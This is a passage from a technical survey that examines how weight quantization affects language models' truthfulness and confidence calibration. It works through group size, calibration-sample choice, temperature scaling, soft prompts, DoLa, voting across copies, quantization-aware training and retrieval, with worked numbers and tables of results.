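Quantizing weights in smaller groups reduces the rounding error on small weights, because fewer of them share a step size set by a large weight. In the rounding example, 0.04 became zero because it shared a group with 0.70. If −0.12 and 0.04 form their own group, their step is 0.12 / 7, or about 0.017. The 0.04 then rounds to 0.034, and the layer's first output is 1.52 instead of 1.40, closer to the original 1.56.

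Smaller groups require storing more scales. One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight, and one for every 32 adds 0.5. For the same extra 0.375 bits, a developer could instead keep about 9% of the weights at 8 bits. Smaller groups shrink the errors everywhere, so they should reduce both lost facts and shifts in confidence. Which use of the memory preserves more truthfulness has to be tested, for example by comparing both versions on factual questions at the same file size.

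### Better-chosen sample text

Fitting the rounding to sample text can cause errors on other text. In the earlier GPTQ example, lowering one weight by 0.01 and raising another by 0.01 did not change the output because their inputs were always equal in the sample. On a text where the inputs are 1 and −1, the output changes by 0.02. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit on the error for new text from the error on the sample and a term that grows with the distance between the rounded and original weights. It therefore adds a penalty on that distance.

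The other approach is to choose a better sample. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, look for questions on which the original model is nearly undecided, because rounding most easily changes those. They score each candidate question by

doubt = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the original's two most likely options. A question with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 scores 0.98, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.10. Their main recipe fills 75% of a 128-item sample with the most doubtful questions and the rest with general text, then runs GPTQ as usual.

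The experiments covered eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits. In one test, built from the SQuAD2 reading questions, the model had to decide whether a passage contained the answer. The table shows how often the quantized models made the same decision as the originals, and how much quantization changed the share of questions judged answerable.

| Sample text for GPTQ | Same decision as the original | Shift in share judged answerable |
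|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 74.5% | 22.7 points |
| Random question-and-answer text | 82.7% | 13.5 points |
| 50% doubtful questions | 81.4% | 16.0 points |
| 75% doubtful questions | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100% doubtful questions | 80.8% | 16.6 points |

Replacing Wikipedia text with ordinary questions brings most of the benefit. Doubtful questions bring a further gain at 75% but not at 50% or 100%, and because the study compared 22 methods, the best result may be partly due to chance. Much of the spread also comes from one model, Llama 3.2 1B. Without it, the 75% recipe matches the original on 93.6% of decisions, and the next best on 93.3%.

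The same recipe reduced truthfulness in the only test that measured it with AWQ. Averaged over the eight models, TruthfulQA accuracy was 53.3% with Wikipedia text as the sample, 49.9% when doubtful questions made up 75% of the sample, and 48.4% when they made up 50%. ECE rose from 0.237 to 0.251 and 0.268, respectively. The drop in accuracy may be partly because the doubtful questions came from science exams and reading tests, which contain few popular misconceptions. Yang and colleagues scored the options by their labels, so a change in the models' position preference might also explain part of it.

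Changing the quantizer can matter more than changing the sample text. On six other multiple-choice tests, NF4, which uses no sample text, matched the original model's answer 86.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the best GPTQ recipe listed beside it.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after quantization. It divides every logit z by a constant T before the model turns the logits into probabilities:

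p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. Developers choose T using questions with known answers. Proskurina and colleagues found that models quantized with GPTQ became less confident in both their right and wrong answers, and a T below 1 would raise their confidence in both towards the original level.

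In the ECE example, the quantized copy gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.95 and 50 at 0.60, and its ECE is 0.125. If every question has two options, a temperature of T = 2.12 lowers the two confidences to 0.80 and 0.55. The ECE falls to 0.024, below the original model's 0.10, but the AUROC stays at 0.66 and the same 35 answers are wrong.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, T. This never changes which logit is largest, so it corrects no answers. With two options, it also keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC can't change. With more options, the order can shift a little, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. But T is the same for every question, so it contains no information about which answers are wrong. *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that quantized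 models are underconfident when right and overconfident when wrong. If so, no single temperature can raise confidence in the right answers while lowering it in the wrong ones.

A single temperature also fits badly when the size of the calibration error varies with confidence. In the example, the less confident group would need a far larger T to bring its confidence down to its accuracy of 50%. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) therefore varies the temperature according to how an answer's confidence ranks among those of other answers.

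Yang and colleagues fitted the best single temperature for each of their quantized models on each test. On the six broader tests, this moved the NF4 copies' average ECE from 0.015 above the originals' to 0.050 below. Because the originals' temperatures were not adjusted, the result shows that temperature scaling reduces calibration error, but not that it closes a gap specific to quantization. Accuracy and agreement with the originals did not change.

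More flexible corrections can change a quantized model's answers. Several of these raised accuracy from 62.0% to about 80% on three tests, including TruthfulQA. The full-precision models scored 64.8%, so restoring lost knowledge can't explain the gain. The corrections probably learned regularities in the tests, such as how often each option is right. The quantized models' agreement with the full-precision models also fell from 79% to 68–69%.

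The constant that Abbas and colleagues added to one option's logit is a different correction, since it can change answers.

### Tuning a soft prompt

Zhong and colleagues recalibrate a quantized model by training a soft prompt, a few extra input vectors inserted alongside the question, while keeping the weights frozen. Unlike a temperature, these vectors affect every later calculation, so they could in principle improve discrimination or change answers.

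The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B in two 4-bit formats, bitsandbytes and GPTQ, on science and common-sense questions. It measured confidence both by the probability of "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct and by the figure the model states. One of its two error measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The other, UBCE, is

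UBCE = P(wrong) × average confidence when wrong + P(right) × (1 − average confidence when right)

UBCE can reward overconfidence. A model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its UBCE is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If it claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its UBCE would improve to 0.30, while its Brier score would correctly worsen from 0.21 to 0.30.

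Quantization raised the error in 41 of 48 measurements, and soft-prompt tuning then lowered it in 38 of 48, but these counts overstate the recovery. Quantization changed Mistral's Brier score by less than 3% in either direction, while tuning cut it by 26 to 44%, so tuning must mostly have corrected miscalibration that the original model already had. For Qwen, tuning raised UBCE by 40 to 53% in all four measurements based on the "yes" probability. The training text came from the same two question sets as the test, so the gains may be smaller on other subjects.

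### DoLa

*DoLa* changes how a model picks each token. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) observed that next-token probabilities computed at each layer keep changing in the late layers when the next token is a name or a date, but settle early for words like "was". They take this late change as a sign of factual knowledge and amplify it.

At each token, the software computes next-token probabilities q_N from the final layer and q_j from each of several earlier layers. It selects the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from the final ones, and scores each token by

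log(q_N / q_M)

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State. The final layer gives Seattle 0.35 and Olympia 0.30, while the early layer gives Seattle 0.30 and Olympia 0.05. The ratios of final to early probability are 1.17 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia, so after normalization Olympia has a probability of 0.84. Very unlikely tokens can have huge ratios by accident, so DoLa excludes any token whose final probability is below a tenth of the highest one.

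Chuang and colleagues worked with the original, full-precision LLaMA models. Fu and colleagues applied DoLa to quantized ones. These are their TruthfulQA results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Version | MC2 | MC2 with DoLa | Truth × Info | Truth × Info with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 58.70 | 66.48 | 16.51 | 24.07 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 56.46 | 65.87 | 13.88 | 17.54 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 56.71 | 65.63 | 14.05 | 17.18 |
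| AQLM with PV-tuning, 1x16, 2-bit | 51.70 | 64.40 | 26.39 | 32.24 |
| AQLM with PV-tuning, 2x8, 2-bit | 49.53 | 64.04 | 16.36 | 26.73 |

DoLa raises the AWQ copy's Truth × Info score from 13.88 to 17.54, above the original model's 16.51 without DoLa. But DoLa also raises the original's score to 24.07, so the gap between them widens from 2.63 points to 6.53. Both gains come mostly from more informative replies. The share of true replies rises by only 1.2 points for the AWQ copy and 3.9 for the original.

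The MC2 gap narrows from 2.24 points to 0.61, but this is weak evidence of recovery because MC2 barely separates the intact model from a badly damaged copy. The 2x8 copy also comes within 2.5 points of the treated original, although it judged negated statements no better than chance. A scoring detail may be the cause. When Chuang and colleagues scored ready-made answers, they gave each excluded token a log-score of −1000, which makes the whole answer's probability practically zero. The answer with the fewest excluded tokens then gets nearly all the probability, regardless of how likely the others were under the model. MC1 fell slightly for the original and both 4-bit copies.

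Llama 2 13B Chat showed a different pattern. Treatment raised the Truth × Info score of its AWQ copy from 35.77 to 37.68 and that of the original from 38.98 to 40.01. The gap narrowed, but the treated copy still scored below the untreated original. Two models are too few to tell which pattern is more common.

DoLa can suppress a misconception only if the misconception is already probable in the early layers and the truth emerges later. If a model has learned the misconception so well that it also emerges late, contrasting the late layers with the early ones would strengthen it.

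### Voting between copies

*Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives 3-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit copies of one model the same question and takes the majority answer. The method discards invalid replies, and in most tests refusals too, and uses the answer from the copy with the most bits to break ties. For Llama 2 13B Chat, voting beat the 16-bit original by up to 5.8% on tests of robustness, ethics and unfamiliar input. Part of the gain comes from discarding refusals, because another copy's answer replaces them. The full-precision 7B model still scored higher than the vote.

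Three copies at 3, 4 and 8 bits take up 15 bits per weight, almost as much as the 16-bit original, so voting saves little memory unless the software loads the copies one at a time. Lu and colleagues did not measure truthfulness. Voting could correct an answer that only one copy got wrong, but not a misconception that all three share.

### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training trains a model with rounded weights. The software keeps a precise version of each weight, rounds it for each computation, and applies training updates to the precise version. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.34 is used as 0.3, and if training moves it to 0.36, it is used as 0.4. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and training gets no signal. The common solution is to ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

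*MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on machine-learning research, includes a task of designing such a method, scored by perplexity. *QATFactory* (2026) uses benchmark accuracy and KL divergence from the original model, which are closer to measuring truthfulness. In one of its procedures, the original model writes responses, and the quantized copy is trained on them to reproduce the original's behaviour. Low divergence usually means few flips, so this training should restore both lost facts and the original's confidence. It also restores the original's misconceptions, because the copy is trained to match the original.

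PV-tuning is the only method of this kind with detailed truthfulness scores. Fu and colleagues tested a 2-bit AQLM version of Llama 3 70B without PV-tuning and one of Llama 3.1 70B with it. The table shows how each model's accuracy on true-or-false statements changed from that of its 16-bit original.

| Statements | Llama 3 70B, without PV-tuning | Llama 3.1 70B, with PV-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | −1.8 | −0.9 |
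| Negated | −2.6 | −2.3 |
| Conjunction | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Disjunction | −22.6 | −6.2 |
| CommonClaim | −4.1 | −3.9 |

The large difference is on disjunctions, which measure truthfulness poorly, and the two models compared are different. PV-tuning also failed to protect the 2x8 version of the 8B model. The evidence that further training recovers truthfulness at 2 bits is therefore weak.

Training a model to be more confident when it is right can also fail to make its confidence a better guide to correctness. Cacioli fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 651 science questions with this aim. The gap in average log-probability between its right and wrong science answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152. But meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, went from 0.663 to 0.544, a change well within the margin of error. The averages moved apart, but the overlap between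 the two groups did not shrink. He evaluated the model at 16 bits, so the result concerns this kind of training in general.

Some developers train models at very low precision from the start. In a "1.58-bit" model, each weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits to store. Such a model has no full-precision original, so flips and KL divergence don't apply, and a truthfulness score means little without a comparison model of the same file size. Low precision also limits how much the model can know, because each weight holds at most 1.58 bits, less than either estimate of storage capacity that Li cites. A 1.58-bit model should therefore know fewer facts than a 16-bit model with as many parameters, though it could easily know more than a 16-bit model of the same file size.

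### Retrieval

Retrieval searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on facts stored in its weights. A model that has lost the year a museum opened can copy it from a passage. This should suit quantized models if the passages are short, because in Mekala and colleagues' English tests, quantized models fell behind the originals only on much longer texts.

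Some lost facts still matter even with retrieval. If a user asks where the composer of *Prince Igor* was born, a search may return pages about the opera that never mention a birthplace. A model that retains the fact that Borodin composed it can search again under his name, while one that has lost that fact needs to find his name in the first results. Retrieval also doesn't correct misconceptions that the documents repeat.

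The model must also recognize when the passages don't contain the answer, or it may invent one. Yang and colleagues tested this ability with SQuAD2 and found that it depended heavily on the sample text. The choice of sample text may therefore matter more when a small quantized model relies on retrieval than when it answers ordinary factual questions.
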